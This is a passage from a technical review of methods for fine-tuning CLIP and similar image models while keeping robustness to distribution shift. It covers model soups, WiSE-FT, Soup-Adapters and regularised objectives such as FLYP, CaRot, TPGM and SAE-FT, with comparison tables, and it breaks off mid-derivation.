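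The two explanations predict different results. If the weights had left the basin, accuracy partway along the line should be lower than random switching between the models would give. If the models had merely become too similar, averaging their outputs should help no more than averaging their weights. Xiao and colleagues did find that using an ordinary WiSE-FT model as an extra teacher during masked-image training slightly improved both ID and OOD accuracy. The teacher therefore provided a small benefit that the masked-image model did not get from having its own weights averaged with the zero-shot model's.

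## Experiments that average several fine-tuned models (model soups)

WiSE-FT averages a fine-tuned model with its pretrained starting point, whereas a model soup averages several models fine-tuned from the same starting point, usually with different training settings. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Model soups* that a soup is often more accurate than the best model in it, both on ImageNet and under distribution shift. But a soup of 72 CLIP models had no effective robustness left on ImageNetV2, and averaged over five shifted test sets, it kept only about half of the zero-shot model's effective robustness.

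### Uniform, greedy and learned soups

Practitioners often fine-tune a model many times with different learning rates and other settings, keep the version with the highest validation accuracy, and discard the rest. Soups make use of the discarded versions. If the k models have weights θ₁ to θₖ, the uniform soup is

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k.

The result is one network, so it costs no more to run than any of the k models.

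One bad model can ruin a uniform soup. The greedy soup avoids this by adding models one at a time:

1. Hold out some labelled images for validation (about 2% of the training set for ImageNet).
2. Rank the fine-tuned models by accuracy on those images.
3. Start the soup with the best model.
4. Take the next model on the list and average its weights equally with those of every model already in the soup. Keep it if validation accuracy does not fall, and leave it out otherwise.
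5. Repeat step 4 to the end of the list.

On the validation images, a greedy soup can never be less accurate than the best single model. The procedure uses no OOD images.

A learned soup gives each model its own share of the average and finds the shares by gradient descent on the validation loss. This requires holding all the models in memory at once, which is impractical for large networks.

### Seventy-two versions of CLIP

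Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times, choosing the learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs, data augmentation and two other settings at random. Every run started from a linear probe, so each model is an LP-FT model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
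| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy soup, models in random order | 80.79 | 51.30 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Learned soup, separate shares for each layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Learned soup, one share per model | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Greedy output ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Output ensemble of all models | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup used only 5 of the 72 models. It beat the best single model by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 points under distribution shift. The uniform soup was slightly less accurate than the best single model on ImageNet but had the table's highest accuracy under distribution shift.

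The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet and by 4 points on the shifted sets, so choosing one model by its ImageNet accuracy is an unreliable way to get high OOD accuracy. Averaging reduces the risk of ending up with a model that does poorly on the shifted sets. Selecting which models to average by ID accuracy still lowers OOD accuracy slightly, since both greedy methods had lower OOD accuracy than the versions that used every model.

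Wortsman and colleagues point out that a soup needs no training beyond the original search. However, anyone who wasn't already planning to run that search has to train many models to make a soup, while WiSE-FT requires training only one.

### Directions, angles and learning rates

Averaging works here, as in WiSE-FT, because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually lie in the same low-loss basin. Wortsman and colleagues plotted error on the plane in weight space through a zero-shot CLIP model and two fine-tuned versions of it. On both ImageNet and the shifted sets, error formed a basin whose lowest point was not at any of the three models.

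They then measured how much a pair of models gains from averaging:

gain = acc((θ₁ + θ₂)/2) − (acc(θ₁) + acc(θ₂))/2

Averaging two fine-tuned models tended to help more when fine-tuning had moved their weights, θ₁ and θ₂, in unrelated directions from the shared starting weights θ₀, meaning that the angle between θ₁ − θ₀ and θ₂ − θ₀ was closer to 90 degrees. Changing the learning rate, the augmentation or the random seed produced such pairs.

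Averaging two models that differed only in their random seed raised accuracy modestly, from about 79.2% to 79.8% on ImageNet and from about 45.1% to 46.5% on the shifted sets. Averaging three models fine-tuned with minimal, medium and strong augmentation helped more, as the next table shows for two learning rates. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then mean OOD accuracy.

| Model | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ |
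|---|---|---|
| Minimal augmentation | 76.4 / 43.2 | 77.2 / 48.0 |
| Medium augmentation | 78.8 / 43.6 | 79.5 / 46.7 |
| Strong augmentation | 79.1 / 43.8 | 79.3 / 46.6 |
| Soup of the three | 80.2 / 48.0 | 80.1 / 49.8 |
| Output ensemble of the three | 80.2 / 46.3 | 80.2 / 49.4 |

At the higher learning rate, the soup's OOD accuracy was 4.2 points above its best member's, compared with 1.8 points at the lower rate. But it only matched a single model trained with minimal augmentation at the lower rate. A soup can recover some of the OOD accuracy lost to a high learning rate, though a lower rate avoids much of that loss.

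Averaging weights fails at still higher learning rates. When one of the two models had trained at 3 × 10⁻⁴, error rose along the line between their weights instead of falling. Averaging the outputs of such models still works because it does not depend on the weights in between, but ensembles of models trained at moderate rates are more accurate. The greedy soup usually leaves out models trained at high rates because their validation accuracy is low.

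The uniform soup has no such protection. In a preliminary test on text classification, with learning rates up to 10⁻³, the best fine-tuned version of the language model BERT-large scored 88.8 on a paraphrase task, while the uniform soup of 32 versions scored 15.8. Across 20 combinations of language model and task, uniform soups always did worse than the best single model, and greedy soups did better than it in 10.

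### When a soup behaves like an ensemble

Why output ensembles beat single models is fairly well understood, so a soup that behaves like an ensemble should inherit the benefit. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference in loss between the two. For two models averaged with coefficient α, it is

L_soup − L_ens ≈ ½α(1 − α) · (−d²L_soup/dα² + β² · E[Var(Δf)]).

A positive value means the ensemble is better. Δf is the difference between the two models' class scores, and its variance is taken over the classes, weighted by the soup's predicted probabilities. β rescales the scores so that those probabilities are well calibrated.

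The first term depends on the shape of the loss along the line between the models. If the loss curves upward, as in a basin, this term favours the soup. The second term always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the two models give similar scores or when the soup is confident. When the loss is flat and the soup is confident, both terms are small and the soup performs about as well as the ensemble.

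The terms also cancel exactly if the class scores change linearly along the line, because the curvature of the cross-entropy loss then equals β² · E[Var(Δf)]. The analysis of WiSE-FT covers this linear case, in which averaging weights gives the same result as averaging outputs.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on 21 pairs of CLIP models, using ImageNet and the five shifted sets. It correlated strongly with the true difference when they excluded models trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The approximation is not expected to hold for those models because they are far from their starting weights.

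In the CLIP experiments, ensembles tended to be slightly better on ImageNet and soups slightly better under distribution shift, a difference that needs further explanation. Single networks trained to imitate the ensemble also did worse than the soup under distribution shift. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the best such network scored 79.8% on ImageNet and 45.6% on the shifted sets, compared with 80.2% and 48.0% for the soup of three.

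A possible reason, which *Model soups* does not give, is that a soup is closer to the pretrained weights than its members are, as a WiSE-FT model is, while an ensemble leaves its members' weights unchanged. If two models have each moved a distance r from the pretrained weights, in directions separated by an angle φ, their average is at a distance of r · cos(φ/2), which is 0.71r for perpendicular directions. With k perpendicular directions, the distance is r/√k.

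### What a soup keeps of the surplus

Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 48.7% on the shifted sets. The greedy soup improves on these scores by 17.6 points on ImageNet but only 2.1 on the shifted sets, where the best single model is 0.9 points worse than the zero-shot model.

Xiao and colleagues tested the published uniform soup on each set separately, which shows where the gain comes from. Their WiSE-FT model uses α = 0.5.

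| Test set | Zero-shot | One fine-tuned model | WiSE-FT | Uniform soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4 | 75.9 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 55.9 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 68.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.3 | 57.0 | 70.2 | 66.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3 | 39.8 | 47.1 | 47.7 |
| ObjectNet | 44.5 | 39.5 | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4 | 20.0 | 31.9 | 29.2 |

Most of the soup's gain over the zero-shot model comes from ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. Averaged over the other four sets, the soup is only 0.5 points better, and on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A it is worse.

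The gain on ImageNetV2 is also no larger than an ordinary model's would be. The next table shows the results of applying the logit fit from the worked example to this soup and to soups of two larger models, ViT-G/14 and BASIC-L. Accuracies are in percent and effective robustness is in percentage points.

| Model | ImageNet | Expected ImageNetV2 | Measured ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
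| CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 63.4 | 50.4 | 55.9 | +5.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, one fine-tuned model | 75.9 | 63.8 | 64.7 | +0.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, WiSE-FT | 76.6 | 64.7 | 66.6 | +1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, uniform soup | 80.0 | 68.8 | 68.6 | −0.2 |
| ViT-G/14, best single model | 90.72 | 83.39 | 83.76 | +0.4 |
| ViT-G/14, greedy soup | 90.94 | 83.73 | 84.22 | +0.5 |
| BASIC-L, zero-shot | 85.7 | 76.2 | 80.6 | +4.4 |
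| BASIC-L, best single model | 90.83 | 83.56 | 84.42 | +0.9 |
| BASIC-L, greedy soup | 90.98 | 83.79 | 84.63 | +0.8 |

The CLIP soup's effective robustness of −0.2 points is well within the range of models trained only on ImageNet. For example, a standard ResNet-50 is 0.8 points below the trend in the results of Taori and colleagues. For the two larger models, the soup's effective robustness is within 0.1 points of the best single model's. The baseline is an extrapolation at 91% ImageNet accuracy, but this hardly affects the comparison because the soup and the single model have such similar ImageNet accuracy. Souping therefore improves ImageNetV2 accuracy by about as much as the trend predicts from the gain in ImageNet accuracy.

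The results are better on larger shifts. Singh and colleagues fitted a trend to mean OOD accuracy. Their trend predicts roughly 24% for an ordinary model that matches zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and 38% for one that matches the uniform soup. The zero-shot model is about 25 points above that trend, the soup about 13, and the WiSE-FT model about 18. By this estimate, the soup keeps around half of the zero-shot model's effective robustness and WiSE-FT around 70%.

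This comparison does not show which method is better. The soup is 3.4 points more accurate on ImageNet, partly because many of its models were trained with strong augmentation, while the WiSE-FT model was trained with almost none.

### Soups combined with the pretrained weights

The two kinds of averaging can be combined. An appendix to *Model soups* compares soups of CLIP ViT-B/32 with the curves that WiSE-FT traces as α changes. For models fine-tuned with the same augmentation, these curves are often nearly identical even when other settings differ. This had suggested that no choice of those settings could give a better combination of ID and OOD accuracy than the points on the curve.

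The uniform and greedy soups both lay beyond the WiSE-FT curves of all the individual models. Being closer to the pretrained weights therefore can't be the soups' only advantage, because WiSE-FT can move any single model just as close.

Wortsman and colleagues found that interpolating between the soup and the starting weights raised OOD accuracy further, whether the models started from the zero-shot head or a probed head. With a probed head, the starting weights are the pretrained encoder and a head already trained on ImageNet, so the interpolation moves the encoder back toward its pretrained weights but does not restore the text-based head.

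Combining the soup with the pretrained weights is a natural choice for anyone who already has several fine-tuned models, because the soup removes errors that differ between training runs and the pretrained weights help with errors that all the runs share.

### Gains on larger models

Wortsman and colleagues also made a greedy soup from 58 fine-tuned versions of ViT-G/14, a large vision transformer pretrained on Google's JFT-3B dataset. The soup used 14 of them and reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time, and 85.02% on the shifted sets.

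The paper mainly compares the soup with single-model accuracies of 90.78% on ImageNet and 84.68% under distribution shift. These are the best scores any model achieved on the test sets themselves, and they need not come from the same model. A practitioner would have picked the model with the highest validation accuracy, which scored 90.72% and 84.38%. The soup beats that model by 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.6 under distribution shift. An output ensemble matched the soup on ImageNet, at 90.93%, but reached only 84.33% on the shifted sets.

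For BASIC-L, a greedy soup raised mean OOD accuracy from 85.6% for the best single model to 86.4%. The fine-tuned BASIC-L in the earlier WiSE-FT experiments scored only 76.3%. That model had trained with a contrastive loss on half of ImageNet, while the newer ones used ordinary labels, higher-resolution images and stronger augmentation. The change in training recipe thus added 9.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the soup. Even with both, ObjectNet accuracy was 79.9%, below the zero-shot model's 82.3%.

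Soups help less when the pretraining data is narrower. For a ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet-22k, the greedy soup improved ImageNet accuracy less than it did for CLIP with the same architecture and search.

### Errors that averaging can and cannot remove

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives a formula for the expected OOD error of an average of M models. It extends a classic result about output ensembles to averaged weights:

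error ≈ bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) · covariance + locality

- **Bias** is the error that remains in the average prediction over all possible training runs.
- **Variance** measures how much predictions change from one run to another.
- **Covariance** measures how much different runs deviate in the same way.
- **Locality** grows with the distance between the models' weights, and accounts for the difference between a soup and an ensemble.

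If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5, a single model's error beyond its bias is 1. Averaging ten models reduces this to 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. More varied training settings lower the covariance, but they also move the weights further apart and increase the locality term. The CLIP experiments showed the same trade-off, with larger gains at wider angles until the learning rate became too high.

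Averaging fine-tuned models leaves their shared bias unchanged, which may be why soups do not restore the zero-shot model's effective robustness. If fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs makes every run worse at recognising renditions, that loss is part of the bias and remains after averaging. Zero-shot CLIP has not trained on ImageNet and does not have this bias, so including its weights can help in a way that adding another fine-tuned model cannot.

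Another way to get more varied models is to train them on different tasks. Wortsman and colleagues averaged zero-shot CLIP with six versions of it, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. The soup was 6.4 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on CIFAR-100, which none of the models had trained on. Model ratatouille, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies the idea to a single target task. It takes several existing versions of a pretrained model that were fine-tuned on other tasks, fine-tunes each one on the target task, and averages the results.

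### Soup-Adapters

Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, applied the idea to training with only a few labelled images per class. An adapter is a small two-layer network that corrects the features from a frozen encoder. If x is the encoder's feature vector and a(x) is the adapter's output, the new features are x + r · a(x), rescaled to length 1. The residual ratio r sets the strength of the correction, much as α does in WiSE-FT, and r = 0 recovers the zero-shot model.

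A Soup-Adapter averages the outputs of several adapters rather than their weights, which can't be averaged directly because the adapters' hidden layers differ in size. Placing the hidden layers side by side gives one wider adapter that computes exactly the same average.

The table shows results for CLIP with four labelled ImageNet images per class, six adapters and r = 0.6. Effective robustness comes from the same logit fit as before. The last column is calculated from the paper's results for ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The zero-shot accuracies differ slightly from the earlier ones because Roschkowski added text prompts.

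| Model | Version | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Mean of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Zero-shot | 63.5 | 56.0 | +5.4 | 49.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | Average single adapter | 64.7 | 56.5 | +4.8 | 48.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | Soup-Adapter | 65.9 | 57.6 | +4.6 | 49.6 |
| ViT-L/14@336px | Zero-shot | 76.5 | 70.9 | +6.3 | 74.6 |
| ViT-L/14@336px | Average single adapter | 77.5 | 71.3 | +5.5 | 73.4 |
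| ViT-L/14@336px | Soup-Adapter | 78.7 | 72.4 | +5.3 | 74.4 |

The Soup-Adapter recovers most of the mean OOD accuracy that a single adapter loses, though it remains below the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is slightly lower than a single adapter's, so here too averaging moves the model up along the trend rather than further above it. The model keeps most of its effective robustness because the adapters change it so little. They leave the encoder and the text-based head unchanged and raise ImageNet accuracy by only 2 points, compared with more than 16 for the soups of fully fine-tuned models.

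Soup-Adapters are also less sensitive to the choice of r, which is useful when there are too few labelled images to tune it. In a test with eight images per class, three or four adapters gave a clear improvement, and the benefit levelled off by ten.

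## Experiments with other fine-tuning objectives and constraints

WiSE-FT and model soups average weights after fine-tuning. Other methods change the training itself, by replacing the loss or limiting how far the model can move from its pretrained state. The best of them bring fine-tuned CLIP back to about its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2, they mostly raise accuracy along the trend, together with ImageNet accuracy, and those that match the ImageNet accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning keep at most a quarter of the zero-shot model's effective robustness.

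Most of these methods add a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

L = L_CE + λR

R measures how much the model has changed from its pretrained version, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods differ mainly in which change they measure. Below, r₀ is the pretrained encoder's feature vector for an image, r is the fine-tuned encoder's, and Δr = r − r₀.

### Keeping CLIP's contrastive loss (FLYP)

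FLYP ("fine-tune like you pretrain"), which Sachin Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces cross-entropy with CLIP's own pretraining loss. Each labelled image gets a caption made from its class name, and both encoders train on the resulting pairs. For a batch of N pairs, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between image i and caption j, divided by a temperature. The loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)) + log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ)) ].

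The first term is large when an image matches other captions better than its own, and the second is large when a caption matches other images better than its own. After training, the text encoder supplies the classification head, as it does in zero-shot classification.

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP can also start from the zero-shot head, but it then adjusts each class's weights separately. In FLYP, one text encoder produces all the class vectors, so they change together. FLYP also compares each image only with the captions in its batch instead of with all 1,000 classes. In a batch of 512 ImageNet images, an image has about a 40% chance of sharing its class with another one, and the loss then counts the other image's caption as a mismatch even though it is correct.

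### Matching context predictions and text scores (CAR-FT and Lipsum-FT)

ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so training on it does not reward features that distinguish a photograph from a drawing. CAR-FT (context-aware robust fine-tuning), by Xiaofeng Mao and colleagues, is meant to preserve such features. CLIP's frozen text encoder turns phrases that describe contexts, such as "a sketch of a", into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix C. Applying a softmax to the scores Cᵀr gives a probability for each context. If p₀(x) and p(x) are these probabilities before and after fine-tuning, the penalty is

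R = KL(p₀(x) ‖ p(x)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Changes in the features that do not change the context probabilities do not increase it.

Lipsum-FT, by Giung Nam and colleagues, uses random text in place of context descriptions. With text vectors t₁ to t_M, it penalises changes in the image's score for each one:

R = (1/2M) Σᵢ (tᵢᵀr − tᵢᵀr₀)²

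Each difference equals tᵢᵀΔr, so this is a squared distance between the old and new features that gives more weight to directions in which the text vectors are large. Random text is useful because it covers many directions, including ones unrelated to the ImageNet classes.

### Matching features and outputs

A simpler option is to penalise every change in the features equally, with R = ‖Δr‖². LDIFS, by Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues, is a method of this kind. The masked-image training of Xiao and colleagues applies the same idea to pictures x′ with the main object covered:

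L = L_CE + β · MSE(g(x′, V₀), g(x′, V)), with β = 30.

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two feature vectors. Most of the benefit remains without masking. With CLIP ViT-B/32, matching features on unaltered images gave a mean accuracy of 51.3% over the five shifted sets, 7.1 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning and 1.8 points lower than matching with the object masked.

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* matches the model's outputs instead of its features. Its method, FRR-FT, uses copies of the training images that it has altered with random changes such as rotation or recolouring. For an image xᵢ and its altered copy x̃ᵢ, the loss is

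L = L_CE + (λ₁/N) Σᵢ |f(x̃ᵢ) − f₀(x̃ᵢ)|² + (λ₂/N) Σᵢ KL(f(xᵢ) ‖ f(x̃ᵢ)),

where f₀ is the pretrained model and f the fine-tuned one. The first penalty keeps predictions on altered images close to the pretrained model's. The second does not involve the pretrained model at all and only makes predictions for an image and its copy agree.

With ViT-B/32, the second penalty alone raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 78.6% and mean OOD accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5%. Using both penalties gave 78.8% and 52.2%. Some of the ImageNet gain may come from training on altered images, since strong augmentation also raised ImageNet accuracy in the model soup experiments. Augmentation did not reliably raise OOD accuracy there, so it is less likely to explain the OOD gain.

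To support matching outputs, the paper perturbed the pretrained model's weights, features, class scores and outputs, each by the same amount, and found that perturbing the outputs did the least harm. This is weak evidence because the amounts are not comparable. A numerically small change to the weights can change the outputs a lot.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) also uses a penalty that does not involve the pretrained model. The penalty favours simpler functions and raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and all five shifted sets. This is somewhat surprising, because reliance on simple cues harmed OOD accuracy in the experiments of Trivedi and colleagues. The two results do not necessarily conflict, since a function can be mathematically simple without depending on a simple visual cue.

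### Learning from an average of past weights (CaRot and TRACER)

CaRot, which Changdae Oh and colleagues published in 2024, adds self-distillation to FLYP. The model learns to match the predictions of a teacher, which is an exponential moving average of the model's own weights during training:

L = L_FLYP + λ_SD [KL(q̃ᴵ ‖ qᴵ) + KL(q̃ᵀ ‖ qᵀ)] + λ_OC ‖AᵀA − I‖²

Here qᴵ gives each image's probabilities over the captions in the batch, qᵀ gives each caption's probabilities over the images, and a tilde marks the teacher's probabilities. The last term keeps the columns of the image encoder's final matrix A close to perpendicular, which stops the features from nearly vanishing in some directions. CaRot is also designed to improve calibration, so that, for example, predictions given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

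A moving average has a weakness as a teacher. As training settles, the average catches up with the model, and the penalty fades. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, argue that this happens just when OOD accuracy is most fragile. Their teacher averages the weights from the whole of training and is updated at each step t by

teacherₜ = (1 − ωₜ) · teacherₜ₋₁ + ωₜθₜ, with ωₜ = κ(τₜ) / Σⱼ κ(τⱼ),

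where the sum runs over all steps up to t. τₜ is the fraction of training completed, and κ is a U-shaped curve that is high at the start and end. By the end of training, the first tenth and the last tenth each make up about 20% of the average. With an exponential average at β = 0.999 and 25,000 steps, the first tenth would contribute practically nothing. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report better OOD accuracy and calibration on three CLIP architectures.

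### Limiting how far the weights move (L2-SP, TPGM and SPD)

L2-SP penalises the squared distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, as in the comparisons with WiSE-FT. Projection methods set a hard limit instead. After an ordinary update, they check how far each layer's weights θₗ have moved from their pretrained values θ₀,ₗ, and pull them back if the distance exceeds a radius γₗ:

θₗ ← θ₀,ₗ + min(1, γₗ / ‖θₗ − θ₀,ₗ‖) · (θₗ − θ₀,ₗ)

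The trainable projected gradient method (TPGM), which Junjiao Tian and colleagues published in 2023, limits how far each layer can move from its pretrained weights and learns a separate limit for each layer from held-out data. If a layer has moved twice as far as its limit, TPGM halves the change, as WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 would. SPD, a later method from the same group, pulls only selected layers back toward their pretrained weights.

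*The Geometry of Robustness* tested both with CLIP ViT-B/32. The table shows its accuracies in percent, with effective robustness calculated from the logit fit used throughout.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4 | 56.5 | 68.8 | 41.4 | 32.7 | +6.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 63.8 | 60.9 | 43.3 | 22.5 | +1.1 |
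| TPGM | 74.1 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 | 32.4 | +1.4 |
| SPD | 73.7 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 42.6 | 32.1 | +1.3 |

TPGM moved the weights by 11% of their original size, compared with 38% for ordinary fine-tuning. It recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost on ImageNet-A and about half of the accuracy lost on ImageNet-R, but almost none of the effective robustness lost on ImageNetV2.

### Penalties on interpretable features (SAE-FT)

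A single number in CLIP's feature vector usually has no clear meaning, because the network stores many concepts as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the vector r as a longer list s, in which only a few entries are nonzero, and then reconstructs r from s:

s = TopK(Wₑr), r̃ = W_d s

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on the pretrained features of CLIP ViT-B/16. It encodes each image as 2,048 entries, keeping the 16 largest and setting the rest to zero. Many entries correspond to something recognisable, such as a ladder or red paint.

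Their method, SAE-FT, keeps this autoencoder fixed while CLIP trains. If Δs is the change in the sparse list, the penalty is

R = λ_resid ‖Δr − W_dΔs‖² + (λ_add/p) Σₖ (1 − mₖ)|sₖ|,

where p is the length of the list and mₖ is 1 if entry k was active before fine-tuning and 0 otherwise. The first term discourages changes that the autoencoder cannot express. The second discourages new entries from becoming active, but lets the existing ones grow or shrink. In the paper's illustration, the pretrained model mistakes a fire truck for a pickup truck, and SAE-FT corrects this by giving more weight to the ladder and less to the red paint.

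The autoencoder also shows how much ordinary fine-tuning changes the features. Only 19% of the entries that were active for an image stayed active after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 43% for WiSE-FT and 78% for SAE-FT. However, the autoencoder reconstructed the ordinarily fine-tuned features worse than a constant guess would, so it no longer reliably showed what they contained, and the 19% figure does not mean that the model lost 81% of its concepts.

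### Comparison on CLIP ViT-B/16

The next table shows accuracy in percent after fine-tuning on ImageNet, grouped by the paper that published the results. A dash means the paper did not report ObjectNet accuracy. The last column is again calculated from the logit fit. Younghyun Kim and colleagues proposed StarFT in 2025. It builds on FLYP and keeps the fine-tuned model's responses to descriptions of misleading cues, such as backgrounds, close to the pretrained model's.

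| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From* Xiao and colleagues | | | | | | | |
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 48.3 | 54.0 | 50.1 | +6.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.7 | 70.4 | 64.0 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 35.2 | +0.8 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 52.2 | +1.9 |
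| Masked images | 82.4 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 53.4 | 57.9 | 53.5 | +1.6 |
| *From* Morelli and colleagues | | | | | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 49.1 | – | 44.5 | +1.3 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 72.7 | 71.4 | 49.8 | – | 48.5 | +0.6 |
| CAR-FT | 81.9 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 51.5 | – | 50.0 | +1.6 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 51.9 | – | 51.3 | +1.6 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 73.8 | 77.7 | 52.5 | – | 53.7 | +1.4 |
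| Plain feature penalty | 82.8 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 53.1 | – | 52.4 | +1.6 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 53.4 | – | 52.6 | +1.5 |
| *From* *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* | | | | | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 70.6 | 66.0 | 45.7 | – | 36.1 | +0.2 |
| FLYP | 82.3 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 47.2 | – | 36.6 | −0.2 |
| CAR-FT | 82.7 | 72.9 | 71.1 | 49.2 | – | 43.9 | +0.8 |
| Lipsum-FT | 81.4 | 71.2 | 65.5 | 45.7 | – | 36.1 | +0.7 |
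| CaRot | 82.8 | 73.1 | 71.0 | 48.6 | – | 41.1 | +0.8 |
| L2-SP | 75.5 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 50.3 | – | 52.1 | +4.9 |
| LDIFS | 81.4 | 67.0 | 73.6 | 51.0 | – | 50.1 | −3.5 |
| FRR-FT | 83.3 | 73.7 | 75.5 | 52.7 | – | 50.2 | +0.8 |

Among methods with at least 80% accuracy on ImageNet, WiSE-FT keeps the most effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 1.9 of the zero-shot model's 6.5 points. The ViT-B/16 accuracies in *The Geometry of Robustness* lead to the same conclusion, with 6.4 points for the zero-shot model, 0.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.2 for WiSE-FT and 0.9 for FLYP.

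The newer methods improve accuracy on ImageNetV2 mainly because they improve accuracy on ImageNet. CaRot scores 2.6 points higher on ImageNetV2 than ordinary fine-tuning in the same group of results, and its higher ImageNet accuracy accounts for 2.3 of those points. FLYP gains 1.0 point, less than the 1.7 predicted by the trend. A surplus of 1.6 points is larger than the sampling error, but differences of a few tenths are too small to rank the methods.

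The ceiling on accuracy explains only a little of the loss. CaRot keeps about 31% of the zero-shot model's surplus when the surplus is measured in logits (0.08, down from 0.27), compared with 25% when it is measured in percentage points.

Only L2-SP keeps most of the pretrained model's effective robustness, because it learns less. It achieved 56% of the ImageNet gain of ordinary fine-tuning and kept 77% of the effective robustness. WiSE-FT with a small α makes much the same trade-off. The LDIFS result is harder to believe, because it is 3.5 points below the trend, far outside the usual scatter of ordinary models on this test set.

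Morelli and colleagues found similar results with SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model. Before fine-tuning, it scored 78.5% on ImageNet and 71.3% on ImageNetV2, which is an effective robustness of 4.4 points. This fell to zero with ordinary fine-tuning and to 1.5 points with either WiSE-FT or SAE-FT.

### Drawings, unusual photographs and difficult photographs

Changing the objective makes much more difference on the other test sets. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 6 to 14 points, depending on the paper. The masked-image method, the plain feature penalty and SAE-FT all leave accuracy slightly above the zero-shot level on ImageNet-R and about 5 points above it on sketches.

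SAE-FT's gains on ImageNet-A are large but hard to interpret. It scores 8.1 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-A and 1.6 points higher on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rises so steeply with accuracy on ImageNet that the ImageNet gain alone could account for the whole 8.1 points. A safer comparison is with the zero-shot model, which scores 50.0% on ImageNet-A, while SAE-FT scores 52.6%.

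A fine-tuned model that matches zero-shot accuracy on these sets has still lost some effective robustness, because its ImageNet accuracy has risen by 14 points. Only Xiao and colleagues report results on all five sets, so only their results can be compared with the trend that Singh and colleagues fitted to mean OOD accuracy. By that rough estimate, the ordinary fine-tuned model is 14 points above the trend and the masked-image model is about 22 points above it. The masked-image model therefore keeps about as much of the zero-shot model's effective robustness as WiSE-FT does, nearly three quarters on average.

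### Why a plain penalty does so well

The plain feature penalty in the table uses no text encoder, teacher or autoencoder, yet it comes within 0.3 points of SAE-FT on every test set. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that SAE-FT's gain over the penalty is marginal, and say its main advantage is control over which features change. SAE-FT also performs about as well as WiSE-FT, averaging 64.5% compared with 64.4% on the four test sets that both papers used.

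The linear theory in *TRACER* suggests a reason for the resemblance. The image encoder there is a matrix W that starts at W₀, the text encoder stays fixed, and P is the projection onto the directions that the training images X span. Ordinary fine-tuning ends at

W₁ = W₀(I − P) + W⋆,

where W⋆ fits the training data and is zero in all other directions. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖WX − W₀X‖² changes the solution to

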